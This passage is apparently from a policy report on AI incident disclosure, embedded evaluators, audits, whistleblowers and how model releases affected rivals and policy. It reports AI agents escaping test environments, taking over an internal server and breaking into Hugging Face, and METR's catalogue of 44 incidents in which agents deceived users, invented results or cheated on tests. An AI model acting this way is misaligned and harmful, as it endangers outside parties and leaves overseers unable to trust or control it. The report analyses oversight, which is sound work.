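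The penalties are hard to predict, which probably makes companies more cautious about what they disclose. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices, and such an order could matter more than the fine.

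Federal policy is moving towards protecting companies that report incidents. In November the White House task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*, 2026). On 7 December the administration told regulators to find ways to encourage such reports (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026). Companies will still have to fix the weaknesses they report (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026). But an older law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire on 11 December, EconoTimes reports.

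These measures are mainly for companies that hackers attack, such as banks and power suppliers. In the Hugging Face case, they would most obviously help Hugging Face. They may not protect a developer whose own agents carried out the attack, and even if a federal regulator were lenient, a state could still sue.

The case for protecting developers from fines is strongest for near misses. Suppose OpenAI had told the government on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server, in return for a promise that regulators would not fine it for that. Nobody outside the company had been harmed yet, so no victim would have lost anything through the promise. The government might also have asked whether restarting the tests on 7 July was wise. Once the agents had broken into Hugging Face, the same promise would have been against Hugging Face's interests.

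Aviation law shows how rules can encourage frankness even after an accident. US courts may not use the conclusions in National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in suits for damages, but plaintiffs can still prove the underlying facts by other means. Investigators can therefore write plainly about causes without deciding who pays. A similar rule for AI would still let Hugging Face sue over what the agents did, using its own logs and OpenAI's.

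Any protection would also need conditions. IAPS pairs its safe harbour with legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A deadline would be just as important, because a company that is protected whenever it reports may wait to see whether anybody else finds out. Pilots get ten days to report, a deadline OpenAI would have missed in the Medicare case.

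## Independent audits, embedded assessors and whistleblowers

A report that a company writes about itself can be accurate and still mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence fits all of this, but it would fit a speed-up of 1.2 equally well.

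An outsider can also find that a company has reached the right conclusion for poor reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) judged that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. The same method could easily give a wrong answer for a later model.

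METR needed private material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. According to that review, METR also drew on an earlier one, for which Anthropic had supplied five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Audits, evaluations and embedded assessors

An *audit* compares what a company does with a standard, such as a law or the company's own published rules. An auditor looking at OpenAI's hacking tests would ask what staff were supposed to do when an agent reached the internet, and whether they did it. If no rule covered this, the company could let agents reach the internet and still pass.

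An *evaluation* measures what a model does. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outsiders tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety research group Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A test of the model alone will also miss the many risks that depend on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to an alert.

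An *embedded assessor*, who has continuing access inside a developer, can examine training runs and internal records while a model is still in development, and can ask follow-up questions when an answer seems odd. Such an assessor at OpenAI might have connected the agents' message board in May with the security alert in June. But access alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's own staff had it and failed to make the connection.

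### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) covers the main terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms of OpenAI's four agreements.

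| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | What it can use | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | OpenAI can ask for redaction of confidential material; restrictions on using what staff say |
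| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts | Redaction of non-public material; no results on models used only internally |
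| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire's own analysis platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Anthropic gives assessors broader access than OpenAI does. OpenAI has restricted each assessor to particular questions, although METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff taking part and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

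Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

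Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The Slack messages would probably be the best evidence of what staff knew in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

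The ban on publishing results about internal models is another serious limitation, because the Hugging Face attack came mainly from an internal model. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could not tell the public, only the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay does little damage when the finding is a flaw in a test, but it could be harmful if an agent had broken into somebody's server.

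The assessors' funding also differs. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR accepts free use of models but no cash from the companies it assesses. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to be another of its embedded evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

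Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has had a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Because Accenture earns money when customers adopt Claude, it has an obvious reason not to alarm them.

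In all five arrangements in the table, the assessors are mainly looking for models that deceive or escape their developers, not for harm to the public. That focus is understandable after the events of 2026, but an assessor with the same access could also check how many ChatGPT users have hundreds of messages flagged for self-harm, what OpenAI did about them, and whether its published estimates of distress are accurate. Nobody has announced such an assessment, and the privacy problems would be harder to solve than with agents' transcripts.

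### What redaction did to METR's findings

METR's first big assessment at Anthropic shows how much the right to redact can matter. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic broadly agrees with these findings, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

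Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in November. The company refused to give the committee the full report, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

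This is a reasonable argument against publication, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the problem under investigation. It is a weaker argument for refusing to let a committee or regulator read it confidentially.

METR was able to publish an unwelcome conclusion despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could also tell readers which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. This is much better than a silent omission, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert could reasonably have reached a different view.

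### METR's 44 incidents

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies that built them would act against those companies' wishes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of unpublished information. The assessment covered February and March.

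METR collected cases in which an agent had deliberately acted against its user's intentions, for instance by breaking out of a test environment or inventing results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

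A *system card* is a document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. METR used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents, and kept those described in enough detail. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own tests by skimming more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating and picking the most interesting. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved going beyond the task and some form of deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. This is strong evidence that several companies' training methods can produce agents that knowingly break rules and hide it. The evidence was public two months before the Hugging Face attack.

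The sample can't be used to estimate how often agents do this, because METR did not count the tasks on which they behaved well. It also can't be used to rank the companies. Nearly half of the cases came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, but that may only be because Anthropic looks harder for such cases or publishes more of them.

METR also points out that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But if an agent had erased the evidence, the incident would probably not have reached METR's list. METR acknowledges that there could be much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

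All but the two anonymous incidents in the table came from METR's own testing or from public documents, which is disappointing given that four companies had opened some of their private records to METR. The companies may have had few other incidents on record, or may have already published the worst ones. But they may also not have been searching their transcripts for such cases in early 2026. When OpenAI later searched its old records, it found dozens of control incidents, most of them from after the assessment.

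After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The agreements OpenAI signed in November give some assessors some of this access, but only for planned assessments, so the next serious incident will need a new negotiation.

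### Whether an invited assessor can be independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR also accepts free use of models, which is worth a great deal of money. It has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

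Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. This comparison annoys Gyges more than anything else in the plan, and the complaint seems right. A bank examiner works for the government and cannot be removed by the bank, whereas METR's team has desks and laptops because Anthropic chose to provide them.

The argument about funding is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million that METR received from a programme at the research organisation RAND back to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof of any understanding that the money would go to METR. Even if the funders preferred METR, that would not show they influenced its findings.

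The best evidence for the objection comes from the Hugging Face investigators, who admitted that the hope of future invitations affected how they wrote their report. Few auditors would volunteer this, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that hope. It probably also affects decisions that a report doesn't show, such as how hard to push for another week of access.

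METR's record counts against the strongest version of the objection, that an invited assessor is worthless. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, contradicted OpenAI's account of its agents' motives in August, and said in November that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please the companies would have done none of this. Such findings may embarrass a company, but no assessor is yet known to have published one that would stop a product launch.

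Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, makes a different case for voluntary work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that auditors would have little to audit, because companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are any good.

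This answers Gyges well when the evidence is published. Readers of METR's Hugging Face report could see how it had sampled the transcripts, how it had checked the sample and what the agents had written, so they could judge the work without knowing who METR's staff socialize with. The answer mostly fails for the November assessment of Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence that would have let outsiders judge the assessors. Voluntary access is therefore a good way to bring out facts that other people can check, but a poor basis for taking anyone's word that a company is safe.

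### Audits required by law

Illinois's law SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits starting in 2028. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar requirement. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but these tests are not audits of the company.

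How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend heavily on the standard auditors use. If they check a developer only against its own published framework, a company can make the audit easier by promising less. Cotra's worry applies here too, because a promise to maintain "appropriate" monitoring is almost impossible to break. A yearly audit also does little to speed up the discovery of harm. If an agent breaks into a government website the week after the auditors leave, the auditors might not learn of it for 12 months, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself in less than two months. An audit would do more good if it checked whether the company had searched its records and reported what it found.

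The White House accord of September 2026 is looser. AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because either is enough, a company could keep the pledge fairly easily by hiring a laboratory to test one model, without ever letting anyone examine how the company runs its own agents. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. If the agreements do meet the accord, a company can satisfy it with a pilot lasting a few weeks.

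Financial auditors state how sure they are, based on how thoroughly they checked. In a *limited assurance* engagement, they report only that they saw nothing to suggest the figures were wrong. *Reasonable assurance* requires much more checking and lets them state that the figures are right in all important respects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, with four levels ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

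Labels like these would be useful mostly for stopping a short, narrow audit from sounding like a long and thorough one. A six-week review with restricted access would presumably sit near the bottom of the scale. The top level may be out of reach for now, because an auditor trying to rule out deception would have to confirm that the company had handed over all its records. METR could estimate the completeness of its Hugging Face sample only because the agents had left a separate message board to compare it with.

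### Employees who speak out

An employee may already know about a problem that an assessor wouldn't think to ask about. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document whose rules for the company's chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Outside testers could have found such conversations, but they would probably have taken them for a malfunction, because only the document showed that the company had permitted them. The document didn't show how many children had had such conversations or what happened to them.

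In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, revealed internal research she had copied that came closer to evidence of harm. About a third of the teenage girls surveyed said that, when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. As Facebook pointed out, surveys of this kind can't establish causation, but the documents showed that the company had been studying a possible harm and had kept the results to itself.

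Silence from employees is weak evidence that all is well, because companies can give them a financial reason to stay quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat of losing them could still have kept people quiet.

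California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A product engineer who learned that nobody was reading ChatGPT's self-harm alerts would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, though much harmful conduct is legal.

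EU whistleblower protections are broader. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports about AI companies, and since August 2026 the whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It protects people who go to the press only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

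There is little evidence yet on whether people in AI companies use these channels. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year from 2027. If the first summary contains no reports, it could be because nothing went wrong, staff didn't know about the channel, or they didn't trust it.

Evidence from other industries suggests that protecting employees is worthwhile but often isn't enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where a successful whistleblower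 can receive part of the money the government recovers. SB 53 offers successful plaintiffs their legal fees but no such reward.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's embedded assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may want this rule to protect trade secrets, but it means that such an employee must go elsewhere to report a manager's decision in confidence.

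### Researchers without an invitation

The people who found AI agents' posts on a German wiki, and traces of attempted hacks in web archives, did not need permission because the records were public. Testing a company's model is riskier for researchers. To learn whether a chatbot will help a teenager hide a suicide plan, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which may break the terms of use and look like misuse. The company can close the researcher's account and, in some cases, could sue.

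*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith research done under published rules. To protect accounts, either an independent body such as a university would vet applicants, or developers would give anyone suspended a fair appeal. Account protection may matter more in practice than legal protection, because lawsuits against researchers are rare, while losing an account ends a project immediately.

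The usual objection to such an exemption is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Vetting would prevent much of this, though it favours people at well-known universities over the hobbyists who find many flaws. Developers could also let anyone test for harms such as flattery or bad medical advice, and restrict the exemption only for tests involving weapons or hacking.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Because it concerns computer security, it is also unclear how far it protects someone testing whether a chatbot encourages delusions.

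## How releases and public statements affect rivals, buyers and policy

An assessor could not learn from OpenAI's transcripts whether the launch of ChatGPT made Google hurry. The evidence is in Google's emails and product plans, which OpenAI has no right to see. A developer's public warnings and forecasts raise the same problem, because rivals, investors and officials decide privately how to respond to them.

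### Ways of tracing an influence

The easiest way to check whether a release or statement influenced others is to put events in order of date. A timeline can rule out influence more easily than it can prove it. Training a large model takes months, so if a rival's model appears two weeks after a launch, the rival must have started work on it before the launch.

Internal documents are better evidence, especially if the people who wrote them didn't expect anyone outside the company to read them. They mostly become public through discovery in lawsuits. Interviews can reveal conversations that nobody wrote down, but executives have reasons to remember a rushed decision as planned.

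An *event study* measures how share prices moved when some news arrived. The analyst first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then looks for the part of the change that the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly the share follows the market, both estimated from ordinary months. The result reflects what investors expected, which may differ from what happened.

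The last method compares people who got a model early with people who got it later or not at all. Staged and restricted releases make this possible, because the people without access give some idea of what would have happened to the early group without the model.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model for propaganda and spam. OpenAI released the smallest of four sizes immediately and the others over the next nine months.

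OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse during this time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the experiment, describes discussions of misuse but no actual cases. OpenAI attributed the discussions, which had declined by May, to media coverage of its own announcement. The warning therefore probably gave some people the idea of misuse, though they seemed to have little technical skill. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that skilled and well-funded groups would be harder to observe. It also had no usage records to check, since anyone could run the released versions privately.

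Releasing GPT-2 in stages also let researchers compare its different sizes. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model.

Other developers reacted in different ways. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted similar staged releases, which is good evidence that OpenAI's example influenced them. Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest. Two days after OpenAI's August update, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI's restraint had kept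 a model of that size from the public for about six months. OpenAI released its own full-sized model in November, partly to complete the test of a staged release.

Nobody knows how many of these groups would have built such a model if OpenAI had said nothing. OpenAI had published a paper on how GPT-2 worked and what it could do, so other groups could learn the idea without the weights. A cleaner test would need a similar model that its developer kept entirely secret.

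A staged release can also fail before anyone learns much from it. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a model Google had shown publicly in 2021, so ChatGPT can't have caused Google to develop the technology, but it could have changed when the public got to use it.

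In 2023, the US Justice Department was suing Google for illegally monopolising internet search. It argued that Google had hesitated over generative AI until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans to put ChatGPT into the Bing search engine became public (Fortune, 2023). Google then issued an internal "code red" to add generative AI to all its major products. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan testified that the company had been "gradually developing" the technology out of public view.

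The dates suggest that ChatGPT alone was enough to alarm Google. *The New York Times* reported the code red on 21 December 2022, along with the news that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already redirected several teams. Microsoft announced its enlarged deal with OpenAI a month later. Pichai later denied issuing a code red himself, but the redirection of teams matters more than who used the phrase.

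Documents from a later stage of the case support this. MLex, a news service covering regulation, reported that they showed Google worrying about AI apps taking its share of search, and executives testing new places to promote Google's search engine. By then both sides had an interest in making ChatGPT look important. The government wanted to show that Google moved only when a competitor pushed it, while Google described AI as likely to make its monopoly defunct, according to Courthouse News. Testimony from either side is therefore somewhat suspect and deserves less weight than the documents Google's staff wrote for one another.

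ChatGPT very likely changed Google's priorities, but it is unclear how much sooner Google released Bard as a result. Google's launch schedule from 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, would settle most of this. If Google had already planned to release Bard the following spring, ChatGPT brought it forward by a few weeks. If Google had not set a date, the difference was perhaps a year or more.

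ChatGPT also influenced the outcome of the case against Google. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser and wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Because judges have to give reasons, the ruling is unusually direct evidence that a launch affected government policy, in a way OpenAI could hardly have predicted.

### DeepSeek R1 in the markets and in Washington

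The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025. It was about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek charged far less for it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how share prices reacted to R1 and to Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, which, unlike R1, cost nearly as much as its American rivals.

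| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

These changes are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. If Nvidia normally moves about twice as much as the S&P 500, a 1.5 per cent fall in the index would come with a 3 per cent fall in Nvidia, leaving an abnormal fall of 14 per cent. That figure slightly understates the effect, because Nvidia made up more than 6 per cent of the index and accounted for about one percentage point of its fall.

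Which companies' shares fell is more informative than how far any one of them fell. After R1, investors sold shares in chipmakers, apparently because they took a cheap model as a sign that the industry would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, they mostly sold shares in other Chinese developers, which now had a strong competitor at a similar price. Taboga presents this as an interpretation, not a causal finding. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed war between the US and Iran.

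The choice of dates also affects what an event study finds. A study of 20 January alone, the day of DeepSeek's release, would have found almost nothing. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the peak of public attention a week later, on 27 January, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value that day.

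Investors seem to have been wrong about demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Buyers of AI models didn't leave American companies quickly either. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, closed models from the four leading US developers had 64 per cent of traffic in the week R1 came out and 62 per cent a year later. Their share then fell to 23 per cent by July 2026, though their traffic was nearly 40 times what it had been in the week of R1's release. If R1 contributed to the fall in share, its effect was slow, and later Chinese models also played a large part.

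R1's effect on rivals is easier to document. On 27 January, Sam Altman called R1 impressive in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Developers rarely come closer to saying that a competitor's launch made them go faster. But Altman didn't say which releases, and OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out at the end of January, as the company had promised in December. Four days after the post, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open models. OpenAI released open-weight models that August.

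The effects on US policy are clearest where officials named DeepSeek. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry on 27 January, Texas banned its app from state employees' devices on the 31st, and a week later members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices. These responses would not have taken the same form without DeepSeek, but the app's popularity and Chinese owner probably mattered more to the Texas ban and the federal bill than R1's abilities did.

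Broader policies are much harder to attribute to R1. The White House announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and others to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1's release, too soon for it to have been a response. In April 2025 the government restricted sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip, but it had already tightened its chip export controls in 2022 and 2023. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American open-weight models. R1 may well have strengthened the case for such models, but Meta had been making it for years. Policy drafts from before and after 20 January, or candid interviews with the people who wrote them, could show how R1 influenced these policies.

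### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to selected companies and organisations. This scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Logan Graham of Anthropic expected rivals to release comparable models in 6 to 18 months, and that OpenAI was already finalising one for a small set of companies.

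This forecast is useful because Anthropic made it publicly, so others could check it. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

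That conclusion came partly from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the comparisons used an early version, but Glasswing's members had a stronger one, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about 15 tests into one index and found the stronger version roughly 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. That gives Mythos Preview a lead of about 4 months of ordinary progress, less than Graham's minimum of 6. But the plausible ranges (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5) overlap, so the real lead could have been anywhere from almost nothing to most of a year.

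OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview three weeks earlier. OpenAI already planned a limited release on the day of that announcement. If Anthropic's caution influenced OpenAI, it must have done so before that day or in the details of the release.

The head start made software safer only where people fixed the flaws they learned about, and a few months was too short for much of that work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also told the maintainers of open-source projects about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75.

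Epoch found that 21 notable organisations reported 142 per cent more serious software flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. This doesn't show that they needed Mythos Preview to find them, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a program that people had already searched thoroughly with other AI tools. Running an older model on the same software with the same budget would show how much Mythos Preview added.

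Researchers have begun to use the scheme as evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) starts from the fact that some firms had Mythos Preview before others could get anything comparable. The scheme's members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, which have some of the best security teams in the world, so simply comparing members with other firms would overstate the model's benefit. Comparing how each firm's record changed after April would reduce this bias.

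It would be better if someone other than the developer chose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to do this, partly so that testers wouldn't fear losing access if they published something unflattering. If the board chose at random among qualified applicants, it would also create a randomized trial. The period of early access would still be short. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking, to the public on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

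Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, responded to the announcement by calling an urgent meeting with bank executives about Mythos. SC Magazine UK reports that the government later put export restrictions on Mythos and Fable, then lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards.

It is less clear whether the announcement changed general policy. In early May the administration was considering having the Pentagon test models before government agencies used them, but a source told Axios that this plan was in the works before Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, and the final text rules out using the early-access section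 to create compulsory licensing (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank, traces the order to concern about Mythos but argues that this concern did very little to change the administration's overall approach. This seems right for June, since most of the large developers had already agreed to let the government test their models before release, and the order mainly extended that practice.

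### Whether warnings produce caution or competition

When a company announces a dangerous model, it is hard to separate people's reactions to the model from their reactions to the warning. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview both came with warnings, and people responded to each with some caution and some eagerness. After Mythos Preview, federal agencies and companies around the world rushed to get access. Warning that a tool is powerful enough to be dangerous also promotes it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, makes this complaint and compares Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Epoch's results show that the warning had a factual basis, but they can't show how Anthropic weighed safety against publicity.

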